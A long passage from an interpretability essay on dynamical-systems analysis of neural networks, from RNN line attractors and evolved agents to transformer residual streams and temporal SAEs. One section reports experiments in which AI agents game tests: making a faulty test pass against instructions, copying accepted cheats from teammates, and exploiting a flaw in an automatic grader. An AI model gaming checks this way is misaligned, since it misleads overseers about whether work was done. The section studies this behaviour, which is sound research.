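The best-known application to language is *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four types of recurrent network to read reviews word by word and classify each as positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, trained on Yelp reviews. Plots of its individual units looked like noise, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its state across 1,000 test reviews. The states of an untrained network spread over many more directions.

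The search found about 500 approximate fixed points lying along a single curve, which ran in the direction the network's output depends on. At these points, the effect of a word decayed with a time constant of about 1,000 words along the slowest direction and about 100 words along the next two. By the end of an average review, which has about 175 words, roughly 84% of the first word's effect remains along the slowest direction, compared with about 17% along the next two.

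The linear approximation also shows what one word contributes. Let J_inp be the matrix of rates at which the next state changes with the input. A word x then moves the state by J_inp x, and k words later its effect is

Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · J_inp x)

The sum runs over the eigenvectors. For each one, the dot product with the left eigenvector ℓₐ gives how far the word pushes the state along the direction rₐ, and λₐᵏ gives how much of that push remains after k steps. For the slowest direction, r₁, the dot product was positive for words like "amazing", negative for words like "horrible", and close to zero for neutral words. Since r₁ pointed along the line of fixed points, each word moved the state some distance up or down the line, and the state's final position was the sum of these moves.

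This explanation is far shorter than a list of active parts, and it held for nearly all the combinations of network type and dataset tested. But the linear approximation can't replace the network. It predicted the next state with an error of around 10%, and over a whole review these errors accumulated until it classified much worse than the original network. Simon's two units failed in the same way, with an error that looked harmless after one step.

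Sentiment is also an easy case, because there was little to explain beyond counting. A bag-of-words model, which adds up one weight per word and ignores word order, scored 93.37% on Yelp, against 95.84% for the best recurrent network. On IMDB film reviews it scored 88.53% and beat all four types of network.

The line attractor alone could not account for phrases like "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for words that change how the network processes the words after them, measured by the change in J_inp. They found "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", among others. Such a word pushes the state off the line for about 5 to 10 words. During that time the same input has a different effect, so "bad" no longer counts as it normally would.

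When they removed these movements off the line at every step, the network could no longer handle context but could still add up words. They then gave a bag-of-words model modifier words whose effects fade over time, along with extra weight for the beginning and end of a review. This model reached 95.63% on Yelp and closed about 90% of the gap to the best recurrent network. A simplified model that performs almost as well as the original is good evidence that the explanation leaves out little that matters for the task.

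The movements off the line didn't show up in the two directions with the most variation, which researchers usually plot. Ceni and colleagues likewise found that a network with a two-bit memory used extra directions only occasionally, to switch between states. An account that covers 90% of the variation can therefore still miss how the network handles the word "not".

### Random switching around a single fixed point

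In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) asked how a network whose state changes continuously could jump randomly between discrete states. A hidden Markov model makes such jumps by construction. Their simplest one has two hidden states. The first almost always produces output 1, the second almost always produces output 3, and the model has a 5% chance of switching at each step. They trained recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as a hidden Markov model's, and analysed networks with 150 units in detail.

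Torre and colleagues found only one fixed point in the network, although one might expect two attractors, with noise occasionally knocking the state from one to the other. Without noise, the activity settled at the fixed point from every starting state they tried, as did the activity of networks that imitated models with more hidden states. With noise, the state moved around a closed loop, lingering in two slow regions, one for each output, and crossing quickly between them.

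They traced the crossings to six "kick neurons", three for each direction:

1. While the state lingers in a slow region, the input to the kick neurons is below the level at which they become active.
2. Two larger groups of neurons accumulate the incoming noise and pass it on to the kick neurons.
3. When enough has built up, three kick neurons become active, excite one another and inhibit the opposing three.
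4. The state then crosses to the other region along much the same path, whatever the noise does next.

Silencing the kick neurons kept the state trapped in its region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the region on the other side. Interfering with neurons outside the noise-accumulating groups did not disrupt the switching.

This is a causal explanation of long behaviour, but fixed-point analysis contributed little to it. Torre and colleagues say that linearising around the one fixed point offers limited insight, and they relied instead on many short runs from different starting states. They used the dynamics to find where in the run to look, but they also needed the methods of the parts account to identify particular neurons and switch them off.

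The networks may not imitate the hidden Markov models perfectly. Torre and colleagues describe the networks' switching as quasi-periodic, whereas a hidden Markov model is just as likely to switch on its second step in a state as on its fiftieth. A network could match a model in how often each output appears and follows another, but differ in how regularly it switches. When hidden states were added in a chain, where the model can switch only between neighbours, the networks formed no extra slow regions. But when the hidden states formed a ring, or when the model could switch from any state to any other, the networks formed several such loops, which Torre and colleagues interpret as copies of one reusable piece of dynamics.

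### Transformer layers as time steps

To describe a transformer as a dynamical system, we must choose what counts as time. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, call a network dynamical if its internal state evolves under a rule and influences later outputs, and static if it carries nothing over from one evaluation to the next. By that definition, a transformer is dynamical when it generates text, but not during a single pass through its layers. Much work on transformers nonetheless treats layers as time, perhaps because the state then keeps a fixed size.

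Fernando and Guitchounts studied the residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output, in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded it at 64 points through the layers for the last token of each of 1,000 text samples. Each entry's value correlated strongly with its value at the next point (above 0.8 even in early layers), and the vector moved further per step in later layers. When they plotted an entry's value against its rate of change, the curve circled 10.74 times on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. Some of this continuity is unsurprising, since each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it.

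In their only intervention, they "teleported" the state for one prompt by replacing the vector at a chosen layer with a point on a two-dimensional grid, then tracked where it went. In many cases it moved back toward its normal path, which they describe as attractor-like. They report the best recovery at layers 7, 15 and 23 in their results but place the effect in the lower layers in their abstract. In any case, the network ends before anyone can see whether the state would settle.

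A follow-up, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), comes closer to the original method. It computes the exact Jacobian of every layer in three language models and multiplies each model's Jacobians together. The product shows how a small change at the first layer affects the last. In Llama, only about 7 of 4,096 directions of change had an appreciable effect on the last layer. In OLMo 3 7B, the number fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it, so training produces most of this narrowing.

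They attribute it to a property called non-normality, which also complicates the reading of memory from eigenvalues. Take a made-up rule for two numbers:

a(t+1) = 0.5 a(t) + 10 b(t)

b(t+1) = 0.5 b(t)

The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has two eigenvalues of 0.5, so any displacement eventually dies away, but it first takes the state (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), a tenfold increase. Eigenvalues alone don't reveal this temporary growth. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the equivalent of the 10 from every layer of Llama and kept the eigenvalues, the number of surviving directions rose from 7.1 to 45.4. They did this only in the linear approximation and did not test how it would change the model's text. They also computed each Jacobian for a single token without the preceding text, so the calculation leaves out the influence of earlier tokens on the current one.

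These layer studies mostly describe how representations change rather than explain the change. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) notes that the earlier measures show how much and how fast representations change, and instead fits a linear rule to the transitions for each topic to find the directions of change. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that movement from layer to layer does not determine what the model is computing. The sentiment studies identified what the position along the line stood for and which words changed it, but the layer studies have no comparable findings.

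### Generated tokens as time steps

Tokens are the more relevant measure of time for long behaviour. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, recorded 128 activation values from GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, at each of 256 generated tokens. From each recording they computed two quantities that neuroscientists use on brain signals. The first measures how long fluctuations persist, and its score is highest at a value typical of awake human brains. The second, metastability, measures how much the synchrony between the 128 signals varies over time. They standardised both quantities and averaged them to get a single index.

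Ugail and Howard compared five conditions, with 15 generated texts each. The index averaged 0.41 for prompts that asked for reasoning, −0.19 for the same prompts with very random sampling, and −0.58 for prompts that asked the model to repeat a word. Two versions of the model with damaged later layers averaged 0.17 and 0.19. Ugail and Howard conclude that the index reliably distinguishes these conditions, but of the four comparisons with the reasoning prompts, only the one with very random sampling remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

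The reported figures are also inconsistent. The averages and standard errors for reasoning and repetition imply a t-statistic of about 7.9, but the reported value is 2.48. And GPT-2 wasn't trained to follow instructions, so prompting it for a proof may not have produced anything like reasoning.

Even with better statistics, the index would only describe how the activations fluctuate. It would not identify a state that the model holds or predict what would happen if someone changed that state. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that their conditions differ in several ways, such as the variety and repetitiveness of the words, and that they cannot attribute the differences in the index to reasoning. They also did not search for fixed points. Other researchers have looked for attractors in the text of long conversations, which is a different kind of evidence.

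### Input that keeps changing

The main objection to fixed-point analysis is that it requires constant input. A fixed point is defined for a particular input x and may move or vanish when x changes. If the input changes slowly enough, the state can settle before the next change. Settling takes a few steps when the largest eigenvalue is 0.5, but hundreds when it is 0.99. A language model receives a new token at every step, so its state may not have time to settle. Sussillo and Barak listed analysing networks under changing input as a possible extension.

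They showed that the constant input need not be zero. One of their networks produced a sine wave, and a constant input set its frequency to one of 51 values. Each input had its own fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, and the eigenvalues at that point accurately predicted the frequency. This works when each input lasts for a while. If there are tens of thousands of possible tokens and each lasts one step, finding fixed points for every token would be of little use.

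Another reply is to treat inputs as brief pushes on a network that would otherwise be at rest, as the sentiment studies did. Maheswaranathan and colleagues got the same results when they replaced the zero input with the average word. The later work on "not" recomputed the effect of inputs after the state had left the line, so the analysis did not depend on the state staying near a fixed point. This seems to me the most convincing reply for recurrent networks that read text, because it led to a simple model that nearly matched the original.

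Switching linear models replace the network with many linear systems, switching between them as the state moves. Sussillo and Barak tried this on their moving-average network, using the linear rule of the nearest of 2,000 slow points at each moment. The result followed the real network fairly closely as it responded to a new pulse. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), Smith, Linderman and Sussillo made the approximation part of the training. They trained a recurrent network together with a second network that maps the current state to a point, close to a true fixed point, around which to linearise.

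The Hartman–Grobman theorem supports linearising by guaranteeing that a system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point, provided that no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. A perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue, so the theorem does not apply to it. Trained networks only approximate line attractors, with eigenvalues such as 0.999, so the theorem can still apply, but the region where it holds may be very small.

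Some researchers have therefore moved beyond linear rules. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) fits nonlinear models to low-dimensional surfaces that pass through the fixed points and attract nearby paths. Ceni and colleagues represent a network as a graph whose nodes are attractors and whose links are the switches between them that inputs can trigger. They also compute how strong a push each switch needs, which helps explain why noise sometimes causes errors.

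All of these replies concern small recurrent networks whose inputs do not depend on what the network does. But a language model's output becomes part of its input, and an agent's clicks determine which page it sees next. Even a complete description of how an agent's network responds to every input would not specify which inputs it will receive.

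## The case for treating the network and its surroundings as one system

The situated account includes the environment in the explanation, and it rests on two ideas. The first, situatedness, is that a controller, such as a network, and the environment it acts in produce behaviour together. The second, time-sensitivity, is that an explanation must include when things happen and how fast, as well as their order.

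A made-up controller shows why order is not enough. Suppose it measures the error in an engine's speed at each step and removes 80% of what it measured. If the measurement is up to date, an error of 1 falls to 0.2 and then to 0.04. If the measurement is two steps old, the rule becomes

error(t+1) = error(t) − 0.8 × error(t−2)

If an engine has been running with an error of 1, the error then goes to 0.2, −0.6, −1.4 and −1.56, later rises to 2.15, and keeps swinging further each time. Both controllers measure the error and then correct it, so only the difference in delay explains why one works and the other wrecks the engine.

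Clock time matters less inside a language model, which computes the same next-token probabilities whether the hardware takes a millisecond or a minute. But it can matter in the agent loop, where a web page may change or a login may expire while the model is still writing.

### The Watt governor

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder made the best-known argument for both ideas in "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995). His example was a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed when its load or steam pressure changes. An engineer could build one that measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates a correction, adjusts the throttle valve and starts again. James Watt's governor has no such stages. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, which swing out and rise as the spindle turns faster. A linkage connects the arms to the valve, so rising arms reduce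 the steam and falling arms let more in.

Let θ be the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω the speed of the engine. The arms then obey

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The first term is the outward push of the rotation, the second is gravity, and the third is friction at the hinges. The constants are the gearing n, gravity g, the arm length l and the friction r. When the arms are at rest, both derivatives are zero, which gives cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). If n = 1 and the arms are half a metre long, they rest at about 38 degrees when the spindle turns at 5 radians per second, and at about 57 degrees at 6 radians per second.

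Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms does not represent the speed, because each speed has its own angle only once the arms have settled. After a change in load, the arms need time to move, so the same angle can occur at different speeds. Meanwhile, the angle is itself changing the speed. He thought this mutual influence was too intricate to describe as one thing standing for another, and that cognition might work the same way.

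The governor shows that a device can control something without separate stages of measuring, calculating and acting, but not that brains or language models work this way. Van Gelder did not claim that the governor was a cognitive system. His emphasis on smooth, continuous change fits a transformer poorly, because a transformer proceeds in discrete steps. The mutual influence between a device and its surroundings applies much better, because an agent's click changes the page, which then affects what the agent clicks next.

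### Paired equations for agent and environment

Randall Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, turned this mutual influence into a general framework. He described the agent and its environment as two dynamical systems, each with its own state:

dx_A/dt = A(x_A; S(x_E))

dx_E/dt = E(x_E; M(x_A))

Here x_A is the state of the agent and x_E is the state of the environment. S is what the agent's sensors pick up from the environment, and M is what its motors do to the environment. The quantities after the semicolons are parameters. They affect how a system changes, but that system's own equation does not update them. So each system's state sets the other's parameters. *For Whom the Bell Tolls?* (Wheeler, 1994) explains that the environment therefore influences how the agent's state changes without determining what that state will be.

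Two joined systems can do something that neither does alone. Take a very simple agent with state a and an environment with state e:

a(t+1) = 0.8 a(t) − 0.6 e(t)

e(t+1) = 0.6 a(t) + 0.8 e(t)

The agent settles at −3c if someone holds e at a constant value c, and the environment settles at 3c if someone holds a at c. A researcher who tested either one alone with every possible constant input would always see it come to rest. But when the two are connected and start at (a, e) = (1, 0), they move to (0.8, 0.6), (0.28, 0.96) and (−0.35, 0.94), and continue around a circle forever, completing it about every ten steps.

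The oscillation is a property of the agent and its surroundings together, but anyone who has both equations can calculate it. The example therefore rules out explaining the behaviour from the agent alone, but it doesn't rule out decomposition. In Simon's terms, the link between the two parts is too strong to ignore, even for a few steps.

Fixed-point analysis has trouble with input that changes before the network can settle. *Neurodynamics in the Sensorimotor Loop* (Pasemann, 2017) describes a further difficulty for agents. An agent's sensor signals don't follow a rule of their own, because they mix movements in the environment with the results of the agent's earlier actions.

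### An evolved agent that catches circles

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) gives the most thorough example. It analyses a simulated agent that had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent could only move left and right, and it had seven upward-pointing distance sensors spread over 30 degrees. Each object fell at a constant speed, starting up to 50 units to either side of the agent. The circles were 30 units wide, and the diamonds, with sides of 30 units, were about 42 units wide.

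The network had 14 neurons: seven for the sensors, five interneurons in the middle, and two that drove the motors. Each neuron followed an equation of the form

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + (weighted input from other neurons) + (sensor input)

where sᵢ is the neuron's state and the time constant τᵢ sets how slowly it responds. An evolutionary algorithm chose the weights and time constants by varying them and keeping versions that scored well on 24 test drops. It rewarded only the final distance between agent and object, so nothing in the procedure specified how the network should tell the shapes apart. The best agent scored 99.83% on those drops and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones.

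The agent first moved underneath the object and then scanned back and forth across it. If the object was a circle, the scans narrowed until the agent sat directly below it. If it was a diamond, the agent stopped scanning after about one scan and moved away. Removing corners from the diamond showed that width mattered most, since a single corner on the left or right was enough to make the agent avoid the object.

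Beer explained this at three levels. He began with the whole system, which has 16 variables, one for each of the 14 neurons and two for the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. Plots of the runs formed two bundles that wound around each other, one for objects that started on the left and one for objects that started on the right. The agent caught an object when the bundles met at the centre line. The agent avoided ordinary diamonds, but Beer predicted that it would catch some much wider ones, because wider objects unwound the bundles and would make them meet at earlier crossings. It did catch diamonds at widths of about 48 to 54 and again from about 59.

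Next he separated the agent from the object. For every position of the object, he held the sensor input constant and calculated the speed at which the agent would eventually move. With constant input, the network only settled to an equilibrium. Depending on the object's position, that equilibrium moved the agent toward the object, moved it away, or stopped it, but never made it scan.

The agent scans because its neurons take time to respond, so it keeps moving after it has passed under the object and only then turns back. When it tracks a circle, it eventually enters a region where the equilibrium speed is zero, and it is moving too slowly to leave. A diamond is wider, so the regions that push the agent away are larger and turn it aside earlier. Shortening the interneurons' time constants made the agent much worse at telling the shapes apart, although every connection stayed the same. This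 is an example of time-sensitivity in an actual network, and a wiring diagram without the time constants would not show it.

Two more experiments suggest that the network has no internal label for "circle". When Beer stopped the object at a height of 75, the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond. At a height of 50 it did the reverse. He also swapped one shape for the other during the fall to find out when the agent committed to a response. Its commitment came and went several times and became stable only when the movement was almost over. Beer concluded that the network does not "know" the difference between the shapes, and that the distinction arises only as network, body and object interact.

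The third level was the neurons. During the last scan of a circle, one interneuron inhibits another, which stops the agent's movement. Cutting that connection at the critical moment made the agent overshoot and avoid the circle, as Beer had predicted. This experiment was an ordinary intervention on a part. Beer himself says that explaining how the coupled system produces its behaviour requires not only characterising the system but also splitting it into components and studying how they interact.

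An isolated network can reproduce a run if it is given a recording of its inputs, but this doesn't predict how a change to the network would affect the behaviour. If Beer had recorded the sensor signals from a successful catch and played them back to the network from the same starting state, its motor neurons would have produced the same output. But if someone had silenced a neuron during the playback, the recorded object would have kept moving across the sensors as if the agent had moved normally. Replaying a web agent's transcript has the same limitation, because the altered model receives the old pages whatever it clicks.

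Another evolved robot, which Wheeler describes, shows the effect of changing the environment while keeping the network fixed. Husbands, Harvey and Cliff evolved it to find the centre of a round arena with a black wall 15 units high. From the network and a map of what the robot would see at each position, they predicted a single attractor near the centre. With a wall 5 units high, the same analysis predicted two attractors, both of which counted as success. The robot behaved as predicted in both arenas. The number of attractors therefore depends on the arena as well as the network. Wheeler draws a stronger conclusion, that in most cases removing the environment from an explanation leaves no explanation at all, but the more modest one fits this case better.

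### Dynamics and information in one agent

The situated account is compatible with describing a system in terms of information. In *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer holds that the proper unit of analysis is the whole system of brain, body and environment, and asks how informational and dynamical descriptions of it relate. In 2015 he and Paul Williams applied both kinds of description to an evolved agent that watched one object fall and had to remember its size, then catch or avoid a second object depending on which was larger.

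The information analysis used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If four sizes are equally likely, a neuron with a different level of activity for each carries 2 bits about size, while one that only separates the two smaller sizes from the two larger ones carries 1 bit. Beer and Williams computed this at each moment, so they could follow information about the first object from neuron to neuron and find where the agent stored it until the second arrived.

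In the dynamical analysis of the same decision, every run headed toward the same attractor early in the second object's fall. As the object came closer, the changing sensor input replaced this attractor with two, and the runs separated into catches and avoidances. The information one neuron carried about relative size peaked roughly when the two groups of runs were furthest apart.

These results agree, but neither analysis is a simplified version of the other. A trajectory describes a single run, while mutual information is defined only across many runs, because it depends on how a neuron's activity varies with the size of the object. The accuracy of a probe on a language model is also measured over many examples, so it doesn't show how a particular run arrived at its outcome.

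### What the equations have to correspond to

Philosophers who think explaining something means finding its mechanism accept the mathematics but deny that it explains anything by itself. David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that equations explain a system only if their variables correspond to its parts and activities, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

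A standard test case is a model of two wagging fingers from 1985, by Haken, Kelso and Bunz. If φ is the difference in phase between the fingers, then

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Moving together (φ = 0) is always stable when a and b are positive, while alternating (φ = 180°) is stable only when b is greater than a/4. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up, so people who start out alternating suddenly switch to moving together. The equation captures the switch, but a and b do not stand for any particular nerve or muscle. *Mental machines*, an essay in the journal *Biology & Philosophy*, points out that if a mechanical device moved someone's fingers in the same pattern, the same equation would describe the movement. On Kaplan and Craver's view, the equation therefore describes the switch without explaining it.

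The philosopher William Bechtel takes a more conciliatory position, which he calls dynamic mechanistic explanation. Researchers identify the parts and what each one does, then use equations to model how the parts behave together over time. The essay defends a similar combination, in which researchers divide a mental capacity into functions and match each function to the dynamics of a part of the brain. One example is a group of neurons whose firing builds up with incoming evidence until it reaches a threshold and triggers a decision.

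Beer's work on the circle-catching agent meets this standard. Its equations refer to particular neurons, a body and an object, and the philosopher Carlos Zednik reads agents of this kind as mechanisms with two interacting parts, the agent and the environment. Beer has since written, in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system alone is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. Mitchell made a similar point to van Gelder in 1998, arguing in *Theories of structure versus theories of change* that a full account of cognition needs both computational and dynamical notions. So the two sides are closer than they appear from their slogans. They still disagree mainly about which parts an explanation must include, especially whether the environment is one of them.

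That depends partly on which quantities a modeller treats as constant. The governor equation above treats the engine's speed as fixed, even though the governor exists to change it, and a separate equation then lets the speed vary. Beer likewise froze the falling object to find the network's equilibria, then let it fall again. If everything varies, the agent and the object form one system with a single fixed rule. If the object is frozen, the network is a system of its own, whose attractors shift when the object moves. Both descriptions are correct, so being able to write a single set of equations for an agent and its environment is not evidence that the two can't be separated.

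Holding some quantities constant can reveal the discrete steps that van Gelder thought continuous systems lack. In 2007 Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer studied evolved agents with three neurons that had to learn which of two smells currently predicted edible food. They held the inputs constant to find the attractors, and recorded the network's state at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment. The states fell into a few clusters, and the agent moved between them much like a finite-state machine.

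The error from treating the environment as frozen depends on how much the environment changes while the network responds. A falling object keeps moving while Beer's neurons respond, so freezing it introduces an error at every moment. A web page usually stays the same while a language model writes its next action, so freezing it is almost exact for that one action. The case for the situated account is therefore weaker for a language model's single decisions than for Beer's agent. Over several actions, freezing the page is no longer accurate, because each click helps select the next page.

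### Context as a gap in interpretability

In a related argument, some AI safety researchers say that interpretability has no account of context. Weights are only numbers without an architecture that defines how they are used, and what a model does also depends on the software and tools around it. These researchers argue that interpretability results are too closely tied to the set-up in which they were obtained, while abstract theories of intelligent agents are too general to predict what any real system will do. If a company gives an unchanged model a new tool, neither approach offers a general way to work out which earlier findings still apply.

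This seems largely right as a description of current practice. Researchers have so far applied attribution graphs and parameter decomposition, for example, only to single prompts and short contexts. But the lack of a theory of context is not evidence that they are wrong to focus on the weights. They could test one set of parts in many surroundings. The argument is mainly a reason to do so before relying on a finding in a new setting.

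### Cheating that spreads between agents

Other agents are also part of an agent's surroundings, and experimenters can change what those agents appear to have done without changing the weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

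Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

That comparison exaggerates the teammates' influence in two ways. Whether an agent saw a cheat depended on what its teammates had done on the same problem, so a problem that invites cheating would raise both numbers. And 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received that sentence, whereas team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

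Later experiments removed the first problem by planting the record. The following rates are from one that varied the number of accepted cheats:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

On one reading, the group explains the cheating. Along each row, the weights are the same and only the record changes, yet gpt-4.1's cheating rate rises from 9% to 86%. The record's effect also seems to have persisted through the agents' context. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem later in the same conversation, with the record empty again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. Examining the weights alone would not reveal these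 differences between agents.

On the other reading, the weights contain a susceptibility and the group merely triggers it. The record is the same for every model in a column, yet their cheating rates differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view, so it hadn't simply failed to find the trick. If a record of cheating were enough by itself, this model should have cheated too.

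Each reading explains one direction of the table, but we can't use the numbers to divide the credit between them. One accepted cheat added 77 percentage points for gpt-4.1, 41 for gpt-5.6-terra and nothing for Claude Opus 5.5, so the size of the record's effect depends on the model's weights. This supports the basic form of situatedness, which holds that the network and its surroundings jointly produce behaviour. It doesn't yet show that an explanation has to treat them as a coupled system, because the planted experiments had no live group, only a file that stayed the same whatever the agent did. An explanation of how one model responds to one text would cover these experiments, and the parts account aims to provide one.

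Agents are coupled only where they respond to one another. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw six neighbours' previous code, without labels. In each network, one agent was planted to always cheat and 64 to always be honest, and the other 191 were free to choose. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

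Copying cannot explain all of the cheating. In the first round, 11% of the 191 agents cheated, but only six agents, about 3%, could see the planted cheater. Another experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail can also lead agents to cheat. Agents who saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated in 14% of cases, while those who saw an empty record never cheated. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends on the task as well as on the model and the group.

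Researchers could also use these networks to test how much the situated account adds. They could measure how often a single agent cheats for each combination of neighbours' work, then simulate 256 such agents with the same connections. If the simulation reproduced the spread, the group would be an ordinary decomposable system made up of agents and the connections between them. If it didn't, the agents would be carrying something from round to round that single-agent tests miss.

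Cheating can also spread among agents without a planted cheater. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, quotes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on 71 open mathematical problems. The agents had correctly solved 37 in about an hour when one of them discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Such cases are harder to interpret than Vaid's because nobody controlled what each agent saw. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes this point about a separate incident, in which OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually receptive to the exploits.

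Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that a model's susceptibility to other agents could come from its training. Companies train models to help other agents, and this may generalise into a habit of going along with whatever those agents do. If so, the training environment would help explain how the model responds to its present one.

Vaid examined the weights reading most directly with a probe in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The probe detects statements that cheating is permitted, on a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means being told outright that cheating is allowed. Agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49 on average, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap considerably, so this is only weak evidence that the label itself registers as permission. Vaid also trained the probe on different problems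 from those in the test, and the comparison is meaningful only if the same activation direction still represents permission when the context contains a teammate's code instead of an explicit statement.

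## Whether a network's parts keep their meaning as the context grows

Explaining a network's behaviour through its parts assumes that each part does the same job whenever it is active. If a feature stands for "this statement is false" at token 10 and for something else at token 10,000, we can't interpret a record of active features without also knowing what each feature meant at the time. Probes and steering directions depend on the same assumption.

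Two groups have tested the assumption. One worked out the assumptions about time built into SAEs and compared them with real activations. The other followed a single direction through whole conversations.

### What a sum over tokens assumes

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, showed that summing an SAE's loss token by token, which looks innocent, amounts to a claim about language. Let f_t be the feature strengths at token t and R the sparsity penalty. Over a text of T tokens, training minimises

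Σ_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + λ Σ_t R(f_t)

Bayes' rule gives this formula a second meaning. The most probable features, given the activations, are the ones that minimise

−log P(x_1, …, x_T | f_1, …, f_T) − log P(f_1, …, f_T)

The first term measures how badly the features fit the activations, and it becomes the squared error if the misfit is Gaussian noise. The second term is the prior, which is how probable this pattern of features was before anyone looked at the activations. Matching the prior to the sparsity penalty gives

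P(f_1, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λR(f_1)) × exp(−λR(f_2)) × … × exp(−λR(f_T))

A joint probability that splits into a product like this describes independent events, such as separate coin tosses. R is also the same function at every token, as if every toss used the same coin. The SAE therefore assumes that the concepts at one token are independent of those at the next, and that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution at token 5 as at token 500.

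For example, suppose a feature for "this text is in French" is active at strength 1 for 200 tokens. The penalty is 200λ, the same as if 200 unrelated features were each active at strength 1 for a single token. The objective therefore implies the same prior probability for both patterns, even though the first is ordinary and the second would be gibberish.

The assumption about numbers is clearest in the TopK SAE, which replaces the penalty with a rule that exactly K features are active at every token. If K is 50 and an activation late in a document contains 80 concepts, the SAE has to leave out 30 of them or combine some into narrower features, like the "black cat" feature described earlier. The BatchTopK SAE fixes only the average number of active features per token across a batch, but it still includes no assumption that late tokens need more features than early ones.

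However, the data can override a prior. An ordinary SAE will keep its French feature active for 200 tokens if it can't reconstruct the activations otherwise. The prior matters when several sets of features fit the activations about equally well, and the harm it does depends on how far real activations depart from its assumptions.

### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues estimated how many dimensions activations occupy at each position in a text, using two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their estimate is one divided by the average squared cosine similarity between the activations of different texts at the same position. For example, if activations are spread evenly over 100 directions, the average is 0.01 and the estimate is 100. The estimate rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text.

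They take the rise in dimension as a sign that later activations contain more concepts. This evidence is indirect, because they estimate the dimension by comparing activations from different texts. If texts start alike and then diverge, every activation could contain ten concepts, drawn from a few dozen possible concepts early in the text and from thousands later. The dimension would rise, but a fixed budget of ten features per token would still be right.

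The evidence against independence is stronger. The similarity between a token's activation and the activations 5 to 20 tokens earlier varied with the token's position. This violates stationarity, the assumption that the statistics of a process do not change with time. Lubana and colleagues also found that a weighted sum of the previous 500 tokens' activations can reproduce up to 80% of an activation's variance.

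Some of the 80% would be expected by chance. In Llama, 500 arbitrary directions out of 4,096 would capture about 12% of a vector pointing in a random direction, which is why Lubana and colleagues included a random baseline. The calculation also uses the current activation to choose the weights, so it measures how much of the activation repeats earlier material rather than how much could have been predicted. Even so, 80% is very hard to reconcile with concepts that occur independently.

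### Separating what is predictable from what is new

Lubana and colleagues propose a Temporal SAE, which splits each activation into two parts:

x_t ≈ D p_t + D n_t

Here D is the dictionary of feature directions, p_t describes the part that is predictable from the context, and n_t describes the new part. The method works in three steps:

1. An attention layer compares x_t with the earlier activations and builds p_t as a mixture of them.
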